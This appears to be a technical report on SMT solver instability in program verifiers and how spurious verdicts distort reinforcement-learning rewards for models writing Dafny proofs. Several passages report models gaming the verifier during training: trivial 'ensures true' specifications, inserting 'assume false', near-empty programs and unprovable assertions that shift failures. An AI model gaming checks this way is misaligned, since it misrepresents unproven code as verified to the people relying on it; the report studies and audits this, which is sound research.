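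Zhou and colleagues traced the instability of `lemma_from_after` to an unrelated definition this way. Another Verus proof, about positions in a circular buffer, needed a fact added. Verus encodes division with its own function, which guards against division by zero, and Z3 failed to connect that function to its built-in division. Cazamariposas found the instance that connects the two.

The tool repaired 431 of 615 unstable queries (70%), including 69% of the Dafny and F* queries and 77% of the Verus queries. Of the 431 repairs, 375 (87%) changed only one "for all" statement. The median Dafny or F* query that failed by timeout contained 5,965 such statements, but the first edit the tool tried repaired 36% of these queries.

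Zhou and colleagues compare their result with Shake's 29%, but Shake processes a query once, before the solver runs, whereas Cazamariposas needs a successful proof to begin with and can test up to 20 edits, each with 180 mutants. Zhou and colleagues couldn't obtain that proof for seven queries, even with up to 256 mutants, four versions of Z3 and a limit of one hour. Cazamariposas also changes the query rather than the program, so a developer has to find a matching change in the source code. Hiding a function is easy, but an axiom that the verifier adds for a language feature may have no counterpart that a developer can edit.

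The finding that a single statement is often enough fits both sides of the dispute. It suggests that instability usually has a specific cause, in line with the conjecture. But Cazamariposas removes that cause by controlling the solver's input, without changing the solver's behaviour.

### Giving equivalent queries the same text

Input normalization rewrites a query before the solver sees it, so that renamed and reordered copies become as similar as possible. Amrollahi and colleagues do this in three steps:

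1. Sort the assertions by their structure, ignoring the names. For example, `0 <= n < len` counts as `0 <= @1 < @2`.
2. Rename every symbol according to where it first appears in the sorted query.
3. Sort assertions with the same structure again, now using the new names.

If two assertions have the same structure, the first step compares the roles their symbols play in the rest of the query. If this doesn't distinguish them, they keep their original order, so two copies of the query may still end up different.

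A perfect method would have to resolve every such tie. Amrollahi and colleagues show that this is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same shape. Nobody knows whether graph isomorphism can be solved in polynomial time.

They made ten mutants of each query and ran Z3 on them with and without normalization. They scored each of the ten sets by its total running time in seconds, counting every unsolved query as 120 seconds. The spread in the table is the median absolute deviation of the ten scores, a measure of how far they typically lie from their median.

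| Project | Different texts left, of 10 | Spread, before → after | Average score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo (Dafny) | 10 | 264 → 60 | 12,561 → 13,327 |
| Komodo (Serval) | 1 | 80 → 17 | 3,284 → 3,181 |
| VeriBetrKV | 10 | 414 → 169 | 12,623 → 12,612 |
| VeriBetrKV with linear types | 10 | 204 → 173 | 24,889 → 23,971 |
| DICE* | 10 | 559 → 545 | 7,531 → 8,951 |
| vWasm | 3.15 | 9.5 → 0.2 | 2,919 → 3,018 |

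The spread fell in every project, even where all ten texts remained different, though they had become much more alike. In the Dafny version of Komodo, the share of identical lines rose from 0.2% to 88%. But the spread fell only slightly for DICE*, and its average score became 19% worse.

These scores don't show how many verdicts still flip, because the total can stay the same when one query starts failing and another starts passing. Zhou and colleagues report less favourable results for an earlier version of the method, which reduced instability by 20% in one Mariposa project but increased it by 76% in another and by 4% overall.

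Normalization can also make a passing query fail. In one of the 11 case studies, a Dafny query passed with every seed in its original form but failed with every seed when Cebeci and colleagues used Dafny's option to normalize names. Z3 had sorted a disjunction by name, and Dafny's settings made it examine the cases in that order, so the new names put the cases in an order that made the proof fail every time. With perfect normalization, the verifier would give all renamed and reordered copies of a program the same verdict, but it would reject every copy of some correct programs.

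### A smaller solver for studying instability

Z3's size makes all this work harder. It has 657 command-line parameters, and symbol names and assertion order affect its choices in ways the seed doesn't control. Cebeci and colleagues want solver developers to put every arbitrary choice under an explicit seed, so users can explore all the variation by changing one number.

Shah and colleagues propose a smaller alternative to Z3 called Sundance, which has 13,612 lines of code, compared with Z3's 519,367, and uses few heuristics. Its arithmetic component orders variables deterministically and follows a fixed rule at each step. Researchers can also replace the equality, arithmetic or case-splitting component on its own, which would let them test directly whether that component causes instability.

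Nobody has yet shown that Sundance is more stable. Shah and colleagues counted how many queries it solved but didn't measure how its answers varied across mutants. Sundance also solves fewer queries than Z3. On the newer Verus queries, which weren't used to develop it, it proved 90.2% within 60 seconds, compared with 99.8% for Z3 without proof output.

Shah and colleagues attribute part of this gap to heuristics that Sundance lacks, including relevancy filtering, the mechanism behind three of the 11 case studies. They plan to try adding this filtering. Running Mariposa on Sundance before and after that change would show how much the heuristic reduces stability and how many more proofs Sundance finds with it.

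## Three training systems that pay a model for the verifier's verdict

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts means relying on an unstable solver. The three training systems described here turn these verdicts into rewards using Dafny and a form of GRPO, and one also uses Nagini, a verifier for Python. Their developers worried mostly about programs that pass verification without solving the task, and much less about correct programs that fail.

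### Rewards for writing specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to write specifications. The model receives a Dafny program without its specification and returns the whole program with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants added. They first fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples to teach it Dafny's syntax, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs, sampling four answers for each. The models answered without any reasoning in natural language.

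The basic reward has one part for a program that compiles and another for a program that Dafny can verify against the specification the model wrote. A model can get both with a specification that any result satisfies, such as `ensures true` for the `UpperBound` method, which Dafny would verify at once. With this reward, the share of programs that verified rose during training, but the specifications got worse. The models left out clauses that Dafny couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

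Yan and colleagues therefore added a "subset reward" for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. Dafny checks two conditions:

1. If the reference precondition holds, the model's precondition also holds, so the method accepts at least the same inputs.
2. For those inputs, the model's postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

`ensures true` fails the second check because it doesn't imply that every element is at most `ub`. Adding this reward slightly lowered the share of programs that verified but greatly improved the specifications.

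The full reward now depends on several proofs, and a spurious failure in any of them lowers it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the prover "occasionally fails to confirm some valid specifications". A model that learns to leave out clauses Dafny can't prove will also leave out true clauses that Z3 fails to prove.

They tested the models on 300 programs from DafnyComp, a benchmark of programs built from several functions that call one another. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote specifications that verified for 42 programs (14.0%), compared with 25 (8.3%) after fine-tuning alone. The Claude model that had generated the training specifications scored 2.7%.

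Dafny also determined which programs the models learned from. Most of the training programs began as Python code, which Claude translated into Dafny and then revised up to ten times in response to the verifier's error messages. Yan and colleagues kept only the programs that verified. A model had edited the surviving proofs until the solver accepted them, as people had done in the projects in the Mariposa study.

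### Partial credit for programs that build

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gave the model a specification and asked it for the code and the proof. The first run used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It had 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks, all from an existing Dafny translation of APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The run used DAPO with eight samples per task and made an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier.

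The reward had three levels:

- 1.0 if the program builds, verifies and passes a check for cheating.
- 0.1 if it builds and passes the cheating check but doesn't verify.
- 0 otherwise.

The middle level gives the model something to learn from before it can prove much. If each sample has a 2% chance of verifying, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success, and those groups provide no training signal under a plain pass-or-fail reward.

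The mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, although the mean reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752, which Tan takes as a sign of overfitting. The abstract reports a rise in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures include the partial credit, so they aren't pass rates. At a mean reward of 0.581, the pass rate must have been between 53.4% (if every failed program built) and 58.1% (if none did).

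The pass rate overstates what the model learned. Tan examined the logged answers to five validation tasks and found that some specifications were too weak. One exercise about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned 0. Another, about the area of a farm, included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Both proofs were valid, so changing the solver's seed wouldn't have revealed the problem.

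Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty and specification quality, and kept 1,149 of them. The same method did much worse on these. The mean reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 at step 150. Programs that build but don't verify could account for all of the final 0.097, since each receives a reward of 0.1.

A further run used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and let it see Dafny's error messages and try again, up to four attempts in total. A program that verified on the first attempt received a reward of 1.0, and each later attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth attempt earned about 0.42. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier incurred a penalty of 0.5. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after.

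The thesis also compares the 31.1% with the 9.7% that the single-attempt run reached at the end. Tan cautions that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the runs also differ in the model, the reward and the number of attempts. The 5.4% is a better baseline because it comes from the same model, also with four attempts.

The extra attempts added little. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 90 ended with a verified program, and 87 of those had succeeded on the first attempt. In the training logs, 52% of the episodes that began with a failure later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits. The model therefore mostly learned to write better first answers.

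### Credit for each obligation proved

Ma and colleagues designed a more detailed reward and trained models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters on two tasks. In *annotation repair*, the model receives a correct program with its specification and must restore the missing loop invariants, assertions and other proof annotations. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and must write both the code and the proof.

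The tasks come from two benchmarks. DafnyBench contains Dafny programs written by people. SWE-Proof contains 500 Nagini tasks, each of which describes the behaviour required by a real change to a Python project.

Before training starts, the system counts the obligations of each task in five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. Let $N_c$ be the count for category c and $e_c$ the number of failures in that category that the verifier reports for a submission. The share proved is then

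$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)}{N_c}$$

The *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task:

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1.0, preconditions and safety 0.5 each, and invariants and termination 0.25 each. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety obligations, and a submission fails only one postcondition. Its obligation ratio is (1.0 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.83. In annotation repair, loop invariants have the highest weight. This system also checks whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove facts taken from a reference proof hidden from the model.

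The score of a submission is

$$s=\Omega-1.0\,A-3.0\,P+2.0\,V$$

where A is 1 if the submission fails the integrity audit, P is 1 if it contains a construct that bypasses the proof, and V is 1 if it verifies with its proof intact. Each is 0 otherwise. An altered specification fails the audit, and the submission then loses the bonus as well. The result is a clear ranking:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
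| Verified, with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Not verified, but honest | 0 to 1 |
| Verified with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission in the whole episode | −1.5 |
| Proof bypassed, for example with an unchecked assumption | −2 or less |

Early in training, 10% to 45% of the DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the model and task. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the share later fell to nearly zero. One DafnyBench task requires a natural number whose square lies strictly between two bounds, but for some permitted bounds no such number exists. The model detected this and inserted `assume false`. Dafny accepted the program, but the audit lowered its score from 3.0 to −3.0. In another episode, the model submitted an almost empty program, which also verified, and the audit reduced its score to −0.6.

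Fixing the obligation counts in advance stops a model from earning credit for easy obligations it adds itself. But the model can still gain by moving a failure to a place the counts don't cover, as in two of the episodes that Ma and colleagues print.

One task asks for the first pair of array elements that add up to a target. The model's first program searched inward from both ends, which works only if the array is sorted, and the specification doesn't say that it is. Dafny couldn't prove the loop invariants, yet the obligation ratio was 1.0. The model later submitted a correct nested loop without invariants, and its ratio was 0.67. The first program probably scored higher because the ratio for code generation counts only the obligations in the specification. A verifier assumes a loop's invariants when it proves what follows the loop, even if it failed to prove the invariants, so the postconditions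 passed and the failed invariants didn't count.

In a repair task, the model raised its score from 0.67 to 1.0 by adding an assertion that Dafny couldn't prove. Dafny then assumed the asserted fact while checking the postcondition, so the failure moved from the postcondition to the assertion. The bonus of 2.0 still puts every honestly verified program above these attempts, but they can rank highest in a group where nothing verifies.

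### Gains over a pass-or-fail reward

Ma and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model a second time with a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else, and kept the other settings the same. The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that each version solved:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
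| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In code generation, the model trained with the obligation-based reward solved 116 of the 124 held-out tasks, and the one trained with the pass-or-fail reward solved 88. A few unstable proofs could not explain a gap of 28 tasks. In annotation repair, the difference is only two tasks out of 129, which a couple of spurious failures could produce. Ma and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its score on the same held-out tasks, so the trained results are all probably somewhat too high.

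On SWE-Proof, training reportedly raised the success rate in code generation from 56.3% to 100%. No whole number of the 109 held-out tasks works out to 56.3%, so these percentages may come from a smaller sample.

### Twenty turns and a second version of the proof

The model works in episodes of up to 20 turns. In each turn it can verify, run, audit or submit its program, and it receives the verifier's error messages. It can submit several times, and the episode's result is the submission with the highest score. Resubmitting an unchanged program carries a penalty of 0.25.

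This model learned to use its retries much better than Tan's did. Among DafnyBench code-generation episodes in which the first submission failed, the share that ended with a verified program rose from 38% early in training to 54% late in training.

In code generation, the system also scores every submission a second time. A *proof specialist*, a model that Ma and colleagues first trained on annotation repair and then froze, removes the proof annotations and writes its own. The verifier and the audit check this version as well, and the episode uses the higher of the two scores:

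$$s_{\text{codegen}}=\max(s_{\text{direct}},\,s_{\text{assisted}})$$

The specialist can therefore never lower a score. In 165 of 1,589 held-out episodes, the original version failed and the specialist's version verified. A separate training run without the specialist scored 88.7% on DafnyBench, solving six fewer tasks than the run with it.

Ma and colleagues attribute these rescues to proof annotations that the main model had omitted. In one example that supports this, a sorting program failed until the specialist added an invariant stating that every element already placed is no larger than any element still to come. But each rewrite also changes the wording of the program given to the solver, and the reported figures don't show how many proofs passed for that reason alone.

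Two other episodes, both on a method that checks whether a key occurs exactly once in an array, show how much can depend on wording. In one, the model wrote suitable invariants but still failed. It then asserted that the first i elements are the whole array when i equals the array's length. With this line and a few related assertions, the program verified and scored 3.0. In the other, the model wrote nearly the same invariants and submitted 18 times, cycling through logically equivalent assertions about the number of occurrences. None worked, and the episode scored 1.0.

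The successful assertion already follows from the rest of the program, but it prompts the verifier to prove that two sequences are equal. Verus users have to add similar lines. The failure was consistent and came from an ordinary missing hint, so these episodes aren't evidence of proof instability. They do show that a verifier reward can depend on whether the model has learned which wordings a solver needs.

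### Verifier settings that affect the reward

| | Yan and colleagues | Tan, first run | Tan, repeated attempts | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 for the largest model, 4 for the others |
| Chances within each sample | 1 | 1 | Up to 4 | Up to 20 turns |
| Effect of a timeout | No verification reward | 0.1 if the program builds | 0.1 if the program builds, and another attempt if any remain | No bonus of 2.0 |

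The entries for timeouts in the first three columns follow from the reward rules. Tan lists a timeout as a separate verification outcome but doesn't give it a separate score. A correct program whose verification times out therefore receives the same 0.1 as an incorrect program that builds. In the run with repeated attempts, a spurious failure on the first attempt also reduces the reward by at least a quarter of the full amount, even if the model passes on its next attempt.

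Ma and colleagues stop each verification after 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, and they also limit the solver's memory. Their system reports a timeout to the model as a failure to verify, so a program that would otherwise have scored 3.0 scores at most 1.0 if it times out.

Because these limits are on elapsed time, machine load can affect the reward for a slow proof. For the largest model, each training step involves 128 to 256 episodes, and the verifier runs while the model is still generating other answers. DafnyBench programs are short, with a median of 31 lines in the repair tasks, and most should finish well within 30 seconds. SWE-Proof programs are longer, with a median of 135 lines, and Nagini is about three times slower than Dafny, so timeouts are a greater risk.

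Nagini takes a long time to start, so the system keeps verifier processes running between calls, as Dafny's editor support once did. This reuse is another possible source of variation, because earlier calls could affect a verdict if enough of the solver's state carries over.

The results come from Dafny 4.11.0 and Nagini 1.2.0. Ma and colleagues treat the verifier's version as part of the experiment because the verifier defines the reward. They don't mention changing the solver's seed, so the Dafny runs presumably used the default.

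The system also caches verdicts. If the model submits exactly the same text twice within a training step, the system returns the stored verdict instead of running the verifier again. This saves time and prevents differences in machine load from giving identical programs different rewards. However, if the first run times out by chance, identical submissions receive the same timeout verdict for the rest of the step. The cache has no effect on reworded programs, because even renaming a variable changes the text.

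Tan describes the reward as deterministic under a fixed verifier configuration, and Ma and colleagues say the same of their environment, except for timeouts. Both descriptions hold only when the verifier is given identical text. The samples in a GRPO group usually differ in wording, so the verifier can still accept one correct answer and reject an equivalent one.

### Verus and F*

A search in October 2026 found no reinforcement learning run that used verdicts from Verus or F* as its reward. In their review, Ma and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on program verifiers as newer and less developed than similar work on interactive theorem provers. Most of the Verus systems they list use the verifier while generating or repairing proofs and don't change the model's weights. Others use it to check training data.

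Ma and colleagues used Verus only for testing, giving the model they had trained on Dafny Verus versions of HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. Its success rate in code generation rose from 17.2% before the Dafny training to 36.6% after it. In annotation repair, it rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, a difference of three programs out of 84, which could easily be chance.

The improvement in code generation shows that some of what the model learned was not specific to Dafny. It doesn't show that the model's proofs are stable, since Verus also relies on Z3 and each program had to pass only once. The model also struggled with the task's format. In code generation, 70% of its turns contained no action the system could carry out, up from 51% before training.

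### The missing flip rate

The same search found no training run in which anyone measured how often equivalent versions of a submission get different verdicts. The published results therefore can't show how many rejected programs were correct or how many accepted ones had a low pass rate.

The closest figures come from the preparation of the HumanEval tests. Ma and colleagues ran the reference solutions through their own verifiers and discarded the tasks whose solutions failed. One of 132 solutions failed in Dafny and 14 of 106 in Nagini. They don't say why these solutions failed. Some may have failed because of a different verifier version or a time limit, and others may have been wrong, so these figures are not rates of spurious failure.

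A direct measurement would take fairly little compute. Ma and colleagues recorded the text and verdict of every submission, so they could rerun a sample with new seeds, names and orders. At their 30-second limit, testing 60 variants of each of 500 Dafny submissions would take at most 250 hours of verifier time, compared with about 30,000 hours of GPU time for the whole project.

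## What a flipping verdict does to training

Even without a measured flip rate, one can calculate how a spurious failure changes a GRPO update. The examples below are this report's own calculations, and their failure rates are assumptions unless a source is named.

### From unstable queries to rejected programs

A program passes only if the solver proves all of its queries. At Mariposa's rate of 2.6%, and if queries are independent, a program with 20 queries has about a 41% chance of containing at least one unstable query (1 − 0.974^20). In Dafny, such a program has about 20 definitions. For a short exercise with three definitions, the chance is about 8%.

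But the queries of one program aren't independent. They share definitions and background axioms, and often a difficult feature such as products of variables, so unstable queries tend to occur together. In a set of 100 programs with 20 queries each, 52 unstable queries would affect about 41 programs if they were scattered at random, but only 13 if they occurred four to a program.

An unstable query doesn't fail every time. If one query passes 70% of the time and the solver always proves the others, the program passes 70% of the time. A program can also be unreliable even if Mariposa classifies all its queries as stable. For example, a query with a 98% pass rate counts as stable, but a program with twenty such queries passes only 67% of the time if they fail independently.

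### One flip in a group of eight

In this example, the model writes eight answers to one task and receives a reward of 1 for each answer the verifier accepts and 0 for each it rejects. An answer is "correct" if all of its program's queries are valid, so the verifier rejects a correct answer only when the solver fails to prove a valid query. The table shows the advantages that GRPO assigns with and without one such failure.

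| Group | Spurious failures | Accepted answers | Rejected correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, four wrong | None | +1.00 | – | −1.00 |
| Four correct, four wrong | One | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Eight correct | None | 0 | – | – |
| Eight correct | One | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |

When four of eight answers are correct, the flip moves one correct answer from +1.00 to −0.77, the same value as the wrong answers, so training makes that program less likely. The damage is limited because the other three correct answers rise to +1.29. The four still average +0.77, so the update as a whole favours correct answers.

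When all eight answers in a group are correct, the group should provide no training signal, but a single flipped verdict gives one answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. Advantages within a group always add up to zero, so this update can only move probability from one correct answer to the other seven. On tasks the model has solved, the only remaining signal is about which wordings the solver proves, and it contains no information about correctness.

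GRPO also gives this signal full weight. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the squared advantages in a group of eight add up to 8 whenever the rewards differ at all. By that measure, one spurious failure among eight correct answers produces as large an update as an even split between right and wrong answers.

DAPO's filter, which discards groups with identical rewards, does not help with flipped verdicts. Among groups whose answers are all correct, it discards the harmless ones and keeps only those in which some verdicts flipped.

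How much this matters depends on how many tasks the model has solved. Suppose it always solves 900 of 1,000 tasks, gives both right and wrong answers on the other 100, and each correct answer has an independent 2% chance of failing spuriously. About 15% of the solved groups then contain a flip. After filtering, 134 solved groups remain along with the 100 informative ones, so in 57% of the training groups the rewards differ only because of the solver's behaviour.

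Clustering the flips in a few tasks reduces this share. If the same 2% average came from 4% of tasks, each with a pass rate of 50%, only about 36 solved groups would survive, or 26% of the total. But the flips would then affect the same tasks repeatedly.

As the model improves, spurious failures also make up a larger share of rejections, even if the verifier gets no worse, because there are fewer wrong answers to reject. If 2% of correct answers fail spuriously, these failures account for 2% of rejections when half of the model's answers are correct, 15% when 90% are correct, and 66% when 99% are correct.

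### Why partial credit still leaves a large swing

In a solved group, partial credit does not soften a spurious failure, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. Under the reward of Ma and colleagues, a verified program can score 3.0 and an unverified one at most 1.0. If seven answers score 3.0 and one scores 1.0, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. Scores of 1.0 and 0.1, as in Tan's first run, would give the same advantages.

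Partial credit helps only if other answers in the group score even lower. Suppose four correct programs score 3.0 and four wrong ones score 0.5. One correct program then spuriously fails a single postcondition and scores 0.83. Its advantage falls from +1.00 to −0.55; under a pass-or-fail reward, it would fall to −0.77. The drop is still large because the program loses the 2.0 bonus for a complete proof, which leaves its score much closer to the wrong programs' scores than to the verified ones'.

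A flip can also hide a useful signal. Ma and colleagues deduct 0.25 for each turn in which the model produces no valid action. If seven episodes score 3.0 and an eighth scores 2.75 because of one such turn, the eighth receives an advantage of −2.65, which discourages the mistake. If one of the other seven fails spuriously and scores 1.0, that episode receives −2.62 and the episode with the invalid turn receives +0.05, so training no longer discourages the mistake.

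### What the theory of noisy rewards predicts

These examples show single updates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how such errors accumulate over a whole GRPO run. Their simplest model divides the answers to a task into good and bad and describes the verifier by two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference between them is known as Youden's index:

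$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

On average, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If p is the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, p changes over time as follows:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, and correct answers die out if it is negative. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They predict that when J is positive, noise slows learning but does not change where it ends.

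A sound program verifier is a favourable case because it accepts almost no wrong programs, provided that the specification is the one given in the task and the model hasn't bypassed the proof. With an FPR near zero, J is the average pass rate of correct answers. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the verifier rejects every correct answer. The theory therefore predicts that spurious failures slow training without reversing it.

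The slowdown grows as wrong answers become rarer. Under the equation above, if 5% of correct answers fail spuriously, reducing the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 12% more steps than with a perfect verifier, while reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes about five times as many. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as wrong answers disappear, and dividing by it amplifies the signal from those that remain. Spurious failures keep σ from shrinking below a certain level, which limits this amplification. Rad and colleagues derive the general result that, over a long run, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

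Real training runs stop long before the theoretical limit, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, training with clean rewards reached a score of 20.8. With J reduced to 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False positives did more harm, even though the two mixtures are equivalent in direction under the theory.

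The survey also lists results that J does not explain. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Flipping the rewards of whole groups at rates up to 15% left the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, whereas flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Spurious failures resemble individual flips when the answers in a group differ in wording.

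Those experiments also turned some rejections into acceptances, which a sound verifier almost never does. TinyV, a project on mathematics training, is closer to a sound verifier's case because it studied natural false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the answers its rule-based checker rejected were correct, and repairing these errors raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46. Even this many false negatives therefore lowered the score by less than three points, but they came from formatting and notation, not from an SMT solver.

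### Correcting for a known error rate

If spurious failures were equally likely for all correct answers, a training system could correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. In the paper, ρ₀ is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, and ρ₁ is the rate at which it rejects correct ones.

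The *backward correction* replaces each observed reward $\tilde R$ with an estimate of the true reward:

$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

Suppose a sound verifier rejects 20% of correct answers. If the reward is 1.25 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, correct answers receive 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, the same as with a perfect verifier.

The *forward correction* weights each answer in the update by ρ₁ if the verifier accepts it and by ρ₁ − 1 if the verifier rejects it. In this example, those weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. On average, training therefore only makes wrong answers less likely, which still moves the model in the right direction. The correction requires only ρ₁, which is easier to estimate than ρ₀.

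Neither correction works if a system feeds the corrected rewards into ordinary GRPO. Both formulas rescale or shift a reward that has only two values, and GRPO cancels such changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after subtracting the mean and skip the division.

They tested the forward correction with a rule-based checker for mathematics. A small language model re-examined some of the rejected answers to estimate ρ₁ during training. Across six benchmarks, the average score rose from 31.6 to 33.7 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 41.1 to 43.1 for one with 7 billion.

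The forward correction has a drawback for program verifiers. If 2% of correct programs fail spuriously, it gives an acceptance a weight of +0.02 and a rejection a weight of −0.98. Nearly all the learning then comes from rejections, which are less reliable than acceptances when the verifier is sound but unstable. The correction is still right on average, but each spuriously rejected program receives almost the full penalty.

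In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study the opposite situation, where rejections are more trustworthy than acceptances. A program that fails a valid unit test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may be wrong too. Among the programs that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote and that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 65% on TACO. Xu and colleagues therefore update the model only on rejected answers. An SMT-based verifier has trustworthy acceptances and less trustworthy rejections, so the same reasoning would favour giving acceptances more weight, but their experiments don't test this.

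### Do all correct answers share one error rate?

Both the simple theory and the corrections assume that every correct answer has the same chance of a spurious failure. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and note that real verifiers often violate it. Gupta and Joshi similarly call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on a property of the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

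For SMT-based verifiers, the assumption is plainly false. Most of the queries in the Mariposa study were stable, while a few failed often. In Dafny's `add` function, an unused variable was enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection. The chance of a spurious failure thus depends on the text of the answer. For an answer y, the expected reward from a sound verifier can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid y]=V(y)\cdot R(y)$$

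V(y), the provability of answer y, is 1 if all the answer's queries are valid and 0 otherwise. R(y) is the answer's pass rate. This formula follows from the definitions and is not a published result. The simple theory replaces R(y) with one average for all correct answers, so it ignores differences in their pass rates.

If correct programs can again differ in pass rate, training also favors the ones that pass more often. Suppose a model can write the same correct program in two proof styles, one that passes 95% of the time and one that passes 60%. Both earn more reward on average than a wrong program, so wrong programs still disappear. But once only correct programs remain, answers in the 95% style have a positive average advantage and answers in the 60% style have a negative one, so training keeps moving probability toward the 95% style.

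Before that point, a common style can become dominant despite a lower pass rate. In the model of Rad and colleagues, when all correct answers have the same error rate, GRPO eventually concentrates on whichever type of correct answer was most likely at the start. The calculation can be extended to unequal rates. Suppose half the answers are wrong, 40% use a correct style that passes 80% of the time, and 10% use one that always passes. The common style initially gains ground on the more reliable one because the model samples it four times as often. If it becomes dominant enough, the model may rarely sample the more reliable style again.

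Unequal error rates also undermine the corrections. If the verifier tends to reject correct answers with a particular feature, the average correction is too small for those answers and too large for the rest. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how closely the verifier's errors are tied to features the model can make more or less likely.

One experiment covered a case that resembles a fixed solver seed. The artificial verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. It decided each case by hashing the text, so the same answer to the same problem always received the same verdict. Without correction, the trained model averaged 17.6 on the six mathematics benchmarks, below the 20.3 it had scored before training. It reached 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

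J was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35), so the simple theory predicts improvement. The decline without correction is evidence that errors tied to the text can do more than slow training. However, this artificial verifier also accepted 20% of wrong answers, and the test used a single small model, so the result does not show that false negatives alone would cause such a decline. The corrections helped even though their assumption was false, which suggests that an approximate error rate can still be useful.

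Time limits are a common source of unequal error rates because they affect slow proofs most. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained a model with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof. Lean is a proof assistant that checks each step of a written proof and doesn't depend on an SMT solver to find it. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it and the model received too few rewards. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30.

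Kim and Yun suggest that discarding slow proofs steers the model toward shorter, more efficient ones, which may generalize better. If this holds for SMT-based verifiers, a moderate time limit could be useful even though it rejects some correct proofs. Evans and colleagues found that slower queries vary more in running time, so a model that learns to write fast proofs might write more stable ones. But Lean's timeouts don't come from an SMT solver's search, and Kim and Yun did not measure stability.

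### Fresh seeds and fixed seeds

Whether training rewards a high pass rate depends on how the system sets the solver's seed. If it draws a new seed for every check, a text that passes on 90% of seeds earns an average reward of 0.9 and one that passes on 30% earns 0.3, so over many samples training reinforces the first text more.

With a fixed seed, the verdict becomes a property of the text. Dafny behaves this way by default. The robust text may happen to fail under the chosen seed while the fragile one passes:

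| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate across seeds | 90% | 30% |
| Verdict under the training seed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Average reward with the fixed seed | 0 | 1 |
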